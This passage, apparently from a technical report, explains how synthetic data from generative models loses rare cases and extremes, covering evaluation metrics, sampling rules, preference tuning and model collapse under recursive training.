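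Selecting cases by forecast can't replace selecting them by outcome, because a model that never predicts an extreme contributes no cases, and the events it missed go uncounted. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) also warns that comparing models only on forecast extremes can distort the results.

Another remedy is to score every case, but only on the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score does this for values above a threshold t:

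score = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a high chance of exceeding t gets a worse score each time the outcome stays below t. With t at 1.64, the forecast that raised false alarms scored 0.575 in the simulation and the best one scored 0.018. A forecast that always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, so this measure is much better for detecting false alarms than for detecting skill.

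Changing the measure can reverse how models rank. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied a threshold-weighted score to several of the models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They first converted each forecast into a probability distribution, using the outcomes that had followed that model's higher and lower forecasts. The AI models then beat the physics-based model in most settings, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite.

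The conversion corrects for forecasts that are consistently too mild, so the score from Biegert and colleagues measures whether a forecast contains information about extremes. The errors from Zhang and colleagues measure whether a user can rely on the forecast without correcting it. A model that ranks extreme days correctly but understates all of them would get a good score and large errors.

### Checking what a generator leaves out

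Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, adapted precision and recall to compare a sample of a generative model's output with real data. They used a trained image classifier to turn each of 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into a list of numbers, so that similar images became nearby points. They then drew a sphere around each generated point, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the real ones.

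A few strange outputs can inflate recall. An odd generated image has no close neighbours, so its sphere is huge and may include real images that look nothing like it. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes coverage as a more robust measure. Coverage uses spheres around the real images instead and is the share of those spheres that contain at least one generated image. Odd outputs no longer inflate the score, but an unusual real image now has a large sphere, so a generated image that only vaguely resembles it may count as covering it.

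*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists the recall of eight image generators on ImageNet. Seven scored between 0.53 and 0.62, while BigGAN-deep had the highest precision (0.87) and a recall of only 0.28. Spheres around a finite sample leave gaps, so a second set of real images would also score below 1, and a recall of 0.6 doesn't mean that a generator has lost 40% of ImageNet. A developer needs the real images' score as a baseline.

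Recall and coverage are also averages. If a generator stops producing a group that makes up 0.1% of real images, either score would typically fall by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. To detect the loss, a developer has to compute the score for that group alone.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of variety on simple artificial data where they knew the right answer. All six failed many of the tests. In the test most like tail loss, nine of ten clusters in the generated data shrank together. Coverage responded correctly, but the recall measure from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues didn't. No measure could reliably detect a large difference in one feature among many identical ones. Räisä and colleagues conclude that such measures may help rank generators but can't establish that any is good. Problems also appear outside artificial data. *Enhancing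 Stability in Training Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks via Selective Data Matching* (2021) recounts an experiment by DeVries and colleagues in which coverage improved after they greatly reduced the variety of the training set.

The most widely used overall score for generated images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), can improve while rare content disappears. It compares the average features of real and generated images, and how those features vary together, and lower is better. With a single feature,

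FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in 99.9% of real images, and with mean 4 and the same standard deviation in a rare group that makes up the other 0.1%. A generator that reproduces the common images perfectly but omits the rare group has an FID of about 0.00008. A generator that includes the rare group but shifts the feature by 0.01 in every image has an FID of 0.0001, which is worse. A developer who chose by FID would pick the generator that had lost the rare group.

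Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN had quite good FID but very low recall, meaning poor variety, for ImageNet's lemon and broccoli classes. Real photographs of lemons don't vary much, so a generator can miss most of their variation and still have similar averages. FID does get worse when a generator loses a lot of variety, and it was poor for a face generator restricted to very similar faces.

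### Measuring extreme values in generated data

For magnitudes such as rainfall or stock-market losses, a common check is to compare how fast the tails of the real and generated data fall off. The Hill estimator does this using the k largest values in a sample. Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, give the formula:

γ̂ = (1/k) × [log(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + log(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + log(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)]

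X₁ is the largest value, X₂ the next largest, and so on, and the logarithms are natural. γ̂ is larger for heavier tails. The chance of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−1/γ), so 1/γ equals α − 1 in the power law described earlier. Some authors use "tail index" for γ and others for 1/γ. If the four largest values are 20, 15, 12 and 10, then k is 3 and γ̂ is (0.69 + 0.41 + 0.18)/3, or 0.43, which makes 1/γ̂ about 2.3. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar figure, 2.52, for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index.

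Three values are too few for a reliable estimate. For an exact power law, the standard deviation of γ̂ is γ/√k, which is 58% of the true value when k is 3 and 10% when k is 100. But raising k brings in less extreme values, which may not follow the same law, and Lederer and colleagues describe choosing k as notoriously difficult. The estimator also assumes a power law and returns a number even if the data don't follow one.

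Even if the estimate of γ is correct, the generator may produce extremes at the wrong size or rate. A tail with exceedance probability x^(−2.5) has the same γ as one with a tenth of that probability at every large x. *From Global to Tail Convergence* (2026) shows that diffusion models can match the index of the target distribution without matching the scale of its extremes.

A developer can compare how often real and generated values exceed a high threshold. In a test on artificial data, *Self-Regulating Annealing in Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold that true values exceed 1 time in 1,000, and generates ten batches of a million samples. Each batch should contain about 1,000 exceedances, give or take 32. Real data are rarely so plentiful. At that rate, a record of 10,000 days would have about ten exceedances, give or take three, and generating more samples wouldn't make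 the real rate any more certain. The count also doesn't measure how far values go beyond the threshold, so it is best to use several thresholds.

### Rare words and facts in generated text

Counting the distinct words in generated text can miss a loss of variety because the count treats every word alike. Suppose a collection of medical notes names 500 rare conditions. If a model's imitation omits all 500 and introduces 600 misspellings and unnecessary synonyms, the vocabulary grows by 100 words. Confident wording isn't reliable evidence that a model has kept the rare cases either. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that rare but critical findings vanished from generated medical content while false diagnostic confidence masked the loss.

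*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total. Text from a competent chat model can keep a broad vocabulary while its rarest words and phrases become scarcer. The paper therefore also fits a line to the frequencies of short word sequences against their ranks, as in a Zipf plot. A steeper slope suggests a thinner tail. However, legal documents and code are naturally repetitive, so a developer should compare generated text with human text of the same kind.

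Perplexity measures how surprised a language model is by a text. It is

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

where each probability is the one the model gave to the token that actually came next. Measuring it in two directions helps to detect tail loss.

The first direction is to score real text under the new model. If the model has lost some rare content, it gives that content a low probability and its perplexity rises. Perplexity is more sensitive to this loss than accuracy because it uses log probabilities, but it still averages over all tokens. If 0.1% of tokens become 100 times less likely and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only about 0.5%, and if 1% of tokens do, it rises by 4.7%. Scoring a set of passages about rare subjects separately makes the change much easier to see.

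The second direction is to score generated text under the original model, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) did in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Unusually low perplexity suggests that the new model is producing mostly text to which the original assigns high probability. But a model that repeated one common sentence would also get very low perplexity, and text that the new model never generates can't affect the result. Garbled passages raise the average and can hide the narrowing, so the whole spread of scores is more informative than the average alone.

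### How many rare cases does a test need?

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases. For an error of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 246. Those must all be rare cases. If the group makes up 0.1% of the data, a random test set needs about 246,000 items to contain that many.

A model can pass a small test of rare cases and still have a substantial failure rate on them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model that makes no mistakes on 30 rare cases could still fail on about 10% of such cases, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure.

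| Group's share of the data | Random items to estimate a 20% error to within 5 points | Random items to bound the error at 1%, if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,600 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 246,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.46 million | 3 million |

A severe loss takes fewer cases to detect. If deleting a group from the training data raises the model's error on that group from 20% to 80%, a test on 20 of its cases would produce about 16 mistakes instead of 4. Cases that aren't independent provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that one weather event can break records at many neighbouring locations, so thousands of records may come from a handful of heatwaves.

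A targeted test set is more practical. Instead of labelling 246,000 random scans, a hospital could collect 246 scans of the rare disease from specialist clinics. If it knows how common the disease is among its patients, it can weight the result to estimate the effect on overall error. It still needs ordinary scans, because a model that diagnosed the disease in everyone would get all 246 right. The clinics' scans may also show unusually clear or advanced cases, which would make the model look better than it is.

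The main weakness of a targeted test set is that someone must already know which rare cases to collect. Recall and coverage can help because they identify individual real images that the generator's samples don't match, and a person can look through these images for a pattern. But this can reveal only groups that appear in the real sample.

If people can identify and count the items, as with words or species, they can estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next draw is something new at roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. In the Zipf example, a million draws would contain about 150,000 such items, which correctly gives a 15% chance that the next draw isn't in the dataset. The estimate doesn't identify the missing items, so a developer can't use it to decide what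 to put in the test set.

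## How does generated data come to contain too few rare cases?

A generator learns from a finite sample of real data, which already lacks many rare items. Most generators then lose more of the tail. Their design can limit how extreme their outputs get, common sampling rules suppress unlikely outputs, and tuning often favours typical ones. All of this can happen in a single pass, where one model trains on real data and a second trains on the first model's output. Repeating the process can make the loss worse.

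### Items missing from the sample

If an event has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. For large n, this chance is about 37% when p = 1/n, about 5% when p = 3/n, and about 90% when p = 0.1/n.

Suppose a generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If an item appeared once among n real examples, the generator produces it with probability 1/n, so n generated examples have a 37% chance of missing it. If an item never appeared in the real examples, the generator never produces it. Overall, an item with a true probability of 1/n has a 53% chance of being absent from the generated dataset, compared with 37% for a new real dataset of the same size.

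In the earlier example of a Zipf distribution over a million items, a million real draws miss items that together have 15% of the probability. A million draws from this perfect copier would miss items that together have 18%. Generating more data would lower that share towards 15%, but never below it.

On average, copying keeps each rare item's frequency the same. But an item with a probability of 1/(10n) is usually missing from a sample of n, and if it turns up once, the generator produces it ten times too often. Any one generator's tail therefore contains too few different items, and many of those are too common.

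Real generators don't exactly copy the frequencies in their training data. A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, so it can write sentences that the data didn't contain. This helps it produce new combinations of familiar parts, but won't supply the birthplace of a composer who isn't mentioned in the data.

Training also provides little information about the tail. Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual training objectives mostly reward accuracy where data are plentiful, so noise in the last steps of training can determine what happens in the tail. One saved version of a model may cut the tail off, while another may produce unrealistic extremes. They reduced the error by pooling samples from several saved versions, but pooling can't correct a bias they all share. In *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, Yu and Yu (2026) proved that for ordinary diffusion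 models, exponential tails hardly change how fast accuracy improves with more data, but with power-law tails the rate depends on how heavy the tail is.

### Why some generators can't produce a heavy tail

Many generators produce outputs by passing random noise, usually drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, through a neural network. A network is called Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some constant. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out that networks made of linear layers and standard activation functions are Lipschitz. Such a network can't turn light-tailed noise, such as Gaussian noise, into a heavy-tailed output.

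With a single noise value Z and a network g, the proof is short. A slope of at most L means that

|g(z)| ≤ |g(0)| + L|z|

An output larger than x therefore needs a noise value larger than (x − |g(0)|)/L, which gives

P(|g(Z)| > x) ≤ P(|Z| > (x − |g(0)|)/L)

The right-hand side is the tail of the noise, shifted and stretched. Stretching a Gaussian tail widens it, but it still falls off faster than an exponential.

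Suppose L = 10 and g(0) = 0. An output beyond 50 in either direction requires noise beyond 5, which has a chance of 1 in 1.7 million. An output beyond 100 requires noise beyond 10, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10²². Under a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a very heavy tail, doubling the distance only halves the chance.

*Copula & Marginal Flows* (Wiese, Knobloch and Korn, 2019) proves the result for any number of independent noise inputs. If the sizes of d inputs add up to more than s, at least one exceeds s/d. The chance of this is at most d times the chance that a given input exceeds s/d, so the output's tail still can't be heavier than a stretched version of the noise's tail. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that no Lipschitz map turns a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one.

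Jaini and colleagues also tested Real-NVP, a normalizing flow (a generator built from reversible steps). They measured the tails with γ, the quantity the Hill estimator estimates. A larger γ means a heavier tail. The noise had a γ of 0.15 and the target distribution had a γ of 0.81. After training, the model's output had a γ of 0.15, the same as the noise.

If the noise fed to a generator has a maximum size, so does the generator's output. In *Pareto GAN*, Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network with uniform noise on data from a mixture of two Cauchy distributions. Every sample it generated was between −15 and 15, while a standard Cauchy distribution has about 4% of its probability outside that range. With Gaussian noise, the output had a Gaussian tail. Developers sometimes train on the logarithms of the data and convert the output back, which gives a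 log-normal tail. This method worked better but still produced too few extreme events.

The theorem describes the far end of the tail, and L can be very large, so a network with a steep enough slope can match the real data throughout the recorded range and fail only beyond it. Huster and colleagues found that these generators usually fit the training data closely and interpolate well, but don't extrapolate sensibly.

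The theorem is also about magnitudes. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so the theorem can't explain why an image generator omits a rare bird. The limit also doesn't apply to a language model choosing from a list of tokens. Even for magnitudes, the limit depends on the noise as well as the network. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) criticises the default use of Gaussian noise, and *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) proves that normalizing flows can learn heavy tails under suitable assumptions.

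### Temperature and top-p

Even if a language model has learned the right probabilities, developers often change them when generating text. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely options.

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p. It removes the others and rescales the kept probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table applies both rules to four possible next tokens.

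| Original probability | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 93.75% |
| 6% | 4.6% | 0.44% | 6.25% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 0.11% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.62% | 0.012% | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. The squares are 0.81, 0.0036, 0.0009 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.8146. The last option's share is therefore 0.0001/0.8146, or about 0.012%, which makes it roughly 80 times rarer than before.

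These effects multiply over a passage. If a sentence needs three independent choices that each have a probability of 3%, the model would originally write it about once in 37,000 attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, that becomes about once in 740 million. With a top-p of 0.95, the model would never write it.

Developers have a good reason to use these rules, because a model's unlikely outputs include a lot of nonsense. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites research in which higher temperatures were only weakly related to a text's novelty, as judged by readers, and more strongly related to incoherence. But the rules depend only on probability, so they also remove valid rare content. Image generators have similar settings, such as truncation in generative adversarial networks and guidance in diffusion models.

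### Tuning towards typical answers

Before releasing a language model as an assistant, developers usually tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from people's or other models' judgements about which answers are better. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether human raters favour typical text. From a public dataset of ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness scores. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that an untuned language model assigned to it. Raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty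 of 0.07. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and some of the more typical ones may have been clearer.

The paper also derives what happens if a model learns from such ratings. Suppose a rating is an answer's true quality plus a times the logarithm of its probability under the untuned model. Preference tuning also has a penalty, of strength c, for moving away from the untuned model. The best solution is then

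tuned probability ∝ (untuned probability)^(1 + a/c) × exp(quality/c)

For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same, so tuning works like lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + a/c). If a equals c, that temperature is 0.5. Even a perfect training algorithm would narrow the output, because the preference for typical answers is in the ratings.

Tuned models usually produce less varied text, but preference tuning isn't always the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of tuning. For every question in 15 tasks, it measures how much 16 generated answers differ in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the untuned model's variety.

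| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while training on 2.3 million reasoning examples that two other models had written. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources, then lost about the same amount in preference tuning.

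*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu that places the loss at a different stage. Supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, and preference tuning reduced it. Afterwards, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test, every answer meant the same thing. The paper also mentions that researchers traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data. The developer's choice of tuning examples may therefore matter as much as the tuning method.

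Some of the variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured consisted of mistakes. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, a model judge chose the tuned models' stories over the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, even though the tuned stories were much more alike. The Think version's stories also became more varied in wording, with a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but less varied in meaning, with a score that fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

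Nik Khah and Bahreini tested predictability more directly. They used seven versions of two small model families to generate 1,400 very short stories, then measured how surprising each story was under an untuned model from the other family. Tuning made one family's stories 7.0–9.2% less surprising per token and the other's 24–25% less. Almost all the change came with supervised fine-tuning.

They also tested whether tuned models, used as judges, would favor predictable writing and so pass the narrowing on to other models. The judges' estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. The test used only ten story prompts, however, so the true increase could have been as large as about five points. Replacing human raters with model judges wouldn't necessarily make the bias worse.

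Tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

A tuned model may still be able to produce much of what it rarely writes. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities rather than one answer. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the untuned model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at generation time alone can't restore what tuning removed, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

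### What the next model can't learn

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculated how a missing tail affects a model trained on generated data. Their simplest learner memorises items, and answers correctly exactly when the item appeared in its training data. There are infinitely many items, and the item of rank i has probability proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1.

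With an intact tail and n training examples, the learner's expected error is

error = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n ≈ Σ pᵢ exp(−n pᵢ)

because an item causes an error only if all n draws missed it. The learner has almost certainly seen items for which n pᵢ is much greater than 1, and has probably missed those for which it is much less. The boundary is near the rank r where n × r^(−b) = 1, so r = n^(1/b). The probability beyond rank r is proportional to

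∫ from r to ∞ of x^(−b) dx = r^(−(b−1))/(b − 1)

Replacing r with n^(1/b) gives

error ∝ n^(−(b−1)/b)

For b = 1.5, the error is proportional to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

Now suppose the generator never produces any item beyond rank k. The learner always gets those items wrong, however much generated data it has. Their total probability is proportional to k^(−(b−1)), so up to constant factors

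error ≈ n^(−(b−1)/b) + k^(−(b−1))

The second term doesn't depend on n. It becomes the larger of the two when n passes roughly k^b, and after that more generated data barely helps. Here are the errors for b = 1.5 and a cut-off at rank 1,000:

| Training examples | Error with the tail intact | Error with items beyond rank 1,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
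| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 2.4% |

With up to 10,000 examples, a developer couldn't tell the datasets apart by their error, because a learner with so little data misses most items beyond rank 1,000 anyway. With a billion examples, the learner with the cut-off makes about 26 times as many mistakes as the one without it.

A finite real dataset causes a similar cut-off even if nobody truncates anything. If the generator trained on n₀ real examples, those examples include items up to a rank of about n₀^(1/b). Substituting this rank for k gives an error floor proportional to n₀^(−(b−1)/b), which is the error of a learner trained on the n₀ real examples. In this model, even unlimited generated data can't bring the learner's error below what the original data would give.

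A lower temperature thins the tail without cutting it off. It changes the exponent of the generated data from b to b/τ, and the error then falls as n^(−(b−1)τ/b). With b = 1.5 and a temperature of 0.5, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of eight. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and blames temperatures above 1, but its own formula gives narrowing below 1.)

Adding real data eventually removes the floor. If a fraction π of the examples are real, the error stays level until n reaches roughly k^b/π and then starts to fall again. In the example with k = 1,000, a dataset that is 2% real would need around 1.6 million examples, about 32,000 of them real, before the error fell again. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered adding only rare items. This removes the floor if the added items begin just after rank k, but if they begin at rank 2k, the items in between are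 still missing and a floor remains.

Generated data can still be useful when real data are scarce. In the same example, a learner with 1,000 real examples has an error of 9.4%. Adding 99,000 examples from a generator with a cut-off at rank 1,000 would lower it to about 2.6%.

The floor is higher than it would be for a model that can learn from related cases, because this learner can't work out anything it hasn't seen. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Large divisors are rare, since the chance that a random pair has greatest common divisor k is proportional to 1/k². After about 300 million examples, a network had learned some divisors and replaced the others with smaller ones it had learned. The researchers then trained new networks on its answers and compared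 them with networks trained on correct answers. The table shows how many divisors up to 100 each learned, for six ways of writing the numbers as digits.

| Number base | Generated answers, 90 million examples | Correct answers, 90 million examples | Generated answers, 1 billion examples | Correct answers, 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
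| 1000 | 22 | 14 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

At 90 million examples, the networks trained on generated answers did as well as or better than those trained on correct answers, perhaps because the generated answers left out the hard cases. By a billion examples, they had learned exactly as many divisors as the network that generated their data, and every network trained on correct answers had learned more. In base 1000, all ten networks trained only on correct answers eventually learned more divisors than the generating network had, but only two of ten did when half the answers were generated.

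This clearly matches the predicted floor, but the data still contained every input. The pairs with rare divisors had wrong answers, so the experiment combines tail loss with mislabelling.

For their test on ordinary language, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. They then had it rewrite the last quarter of each passage, with temperature and top-p both at 0.9. A fresh copy of Llama 2 trained on the rewritten endings improved less with additional data than one trained on the originals. Mixing in 2% of original passages helped considerably. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of what the generator had failed to learn.

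### How much is missing in practice?

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of human and synthetic text and tested them on 22 collections of mostly human writing. The average perplexity was about 21 for the model trained only on human text and 49 for the one trained only on synthetic text. Among the models trained on both, the one with the most synthetic text averaged about 27, so most of the increase came from removing the last of the human text.

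Perplexity rose from 31 to 130 on European Parliament proceedings but only from 15 to 24 on one collection of medical papers. The increases may have varied so much because perplexity also rises when training text differs from test text in subject or style. Zhu and colleagues also compared the texts themselves and found that the synthetic text covered only a small part of the range of the human text and overused certain short word sequences. Selecting the best synthetic text did little to correct either problem.

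Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured coverage more directly in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. As in the recall measure for images, they represented each answer to an open-ended task as a point, and counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer was within a set distance. They compared the coverage of five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to that of a second sample of human answers of the same size.

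| Task | Covered by models, temperature 0.3 | Covered by models, temperature 1.0 | Covered by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| List words with unrelated meanings | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Write Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

Compared with people, the models did worst on answers far from the centre of the human range. In the fan fiction, they more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with fragmentary prose. Larger models did not consistently do better, and when the output of several models was combined, each added model helped less than the one before.

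Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks. Yang and colleagues warn that it also produced more answers unlike any human answer in the sample. On the unusual-uses task, the share of model answers close to a human one fell from 97.1% to 91.7%. But the share for a second sample of people was 90.0%, so the models' answers were about as close to the first sample as other people's were. The size of the coverage gap also depends on how similar two answers must be to count as close. With a looser threshold, the models reached about 60% of human coverage on the unusual-uses task instead of 40%.

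Word counts also suggest that generated text contains too few rare cases. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that vocabulary grows much faster in human answers than in synthetic ones as the amount of text increases. Human answers scored 89.15 for varied wording and synthetic answers 79.60, but the synthetic answers were about three times as long, which complicates the comparison. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) cites earlier research in which language models overused frequent words and underused rare ones.

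Rare grammatical constructions may be an exception. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) lists several, including one-word fragments like "But!", that appeared at most once in a sample from *The New York Times* but more than ten times in similar samples of generated news. The paper notes that this could be chance, and a newspaper with a house style isn't representative of human writing. The study also found that human writers differ more from one another than from a language model, while language models differ little among themselves.

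For images, the closest equivalent is the recall scores given earlier. They show that some generators miss far more than others, but nobody can tell how much any of them misses without a score for a second set of real photographs to compare against.

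## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on generated data?

Rare cases tend to disappear first, and without added real data, most other variety eventually disappears too. In recursive training, the first model trains on real data and each later model trains on the previous model's output. Each round is called a generation.

The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the earlier data. They can discard it every round, known as "replace", or keep all of it and add the new synthetic data, known as "accumulate". Replacing has repeatedly degraded models in experiments, while accumulating usually keeps their average performance stable. Few experiments have measured whether accumulating also protects rare cases.

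### How repeated sampling loses rare items

Shumailov and colleagues start with a generator that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, like the perfect copier in the single-pass example. It trains on M examples and generates M new ones, then the next generator trains on those and generates M more.

Let fₜ be an item's frequency in generation t. On average, drawing leaves the frequency unchanged:

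E[fₜ₊₁ | fₜ] = fₜ

The expected frequency therefore stays at the item's original probability, q. But the actual frequency changes randomly until it reaches 0, where the item is permanently lost, or 1, where it has displaced everything else. In a finite dataset, every item eventually reaches one of these two values. If P is the chance of ending at 1, the expected final frequency is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P, which must equal q. An item of probability q therefore eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, and the process ends with a dataset of identical examples.

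This theorem gives no timescale, but we can calculate one for rare items in a large dataset. Each copy of an item produces a random number of copies in the next round, one on average. If xₖ is the chance that a single copy has no descendants left after k rounds, then x₀ = 0 and xₖ₊₁ = exp(xₖ − 1). If a real dataset would contain an item λ times on average, the item is missing after k rounds with probability exp(−λ(1 − xₖ)).

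| Expected copies in the real dataset | Missing from the real data | Missing after 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 9 rounds | After 99 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 14% |

An item's chance of being lost depends on how many copies of it the dataset contains, not on the dataset's size. A trillion-word dataset still contains names and facts that occur only once or twice, and most of those would be gone within ten rounds if each round's generated data fully replaced the previous data.

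### A bell curve that narrows

In the second example from Shumailov and colleagues, the generator fits a normal distribution to n values, draws n new values from it, and passes those on. With the usual unbiased formula for the variance,

σ²ₜ₊₁ = σ²ₜ × C/(n − 1)

where C is a chi-squared random variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom. C averages n − 1, so the multiplier averages 1, and the average variance over many runs never changes. Yet in almost every single run the variance tends to zero.

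This happens because falls outweigh rises when changes multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. The logarithm of the variance changes by about −1/(n − 1) per round on average, so a typical run has a variance of roughly σ₀² exp(−t/(n − 1)) after t rounds. With 100 values per round, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. The average over all runs stays level only because a few runs have very large variances.

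The tail thins much faster than the variance falls. If the variance drops by 10%, values more than four original standard deviations from the mean become about 2.5 times rarer. If the variance halves, they become about 4,000 times rarer.

### A language model trained on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues also tested recursive training on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, continued for nine generations, and repeated the experiment five times.

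The models generated text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step and returns a highly probable result. Beam search favours typical text even in a single pass, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of repeated training.

OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on real test articles before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles (lower is better). Later generations trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. The loss was minor when a random 10% of the real data was added back each time, but those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference. Even when no real data was kept, the generated text was prompted with passages from real articles, which made the loop less severe than it sounds.

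The histograms plot the perplexity of each generated passage under the model trained on real articles. Over the generations, more passages had low perplexity, a sign that the output was becoming more typical. A longer tail of very high-perplexity passages also appeared, which the original model would almost never have produced. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about who designed medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

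Some of the output was repetitive, so the researchers tried penalising repetition. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original experiment.

The histograms can't show which rare facts in the articles the later models had lost.

### Clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images

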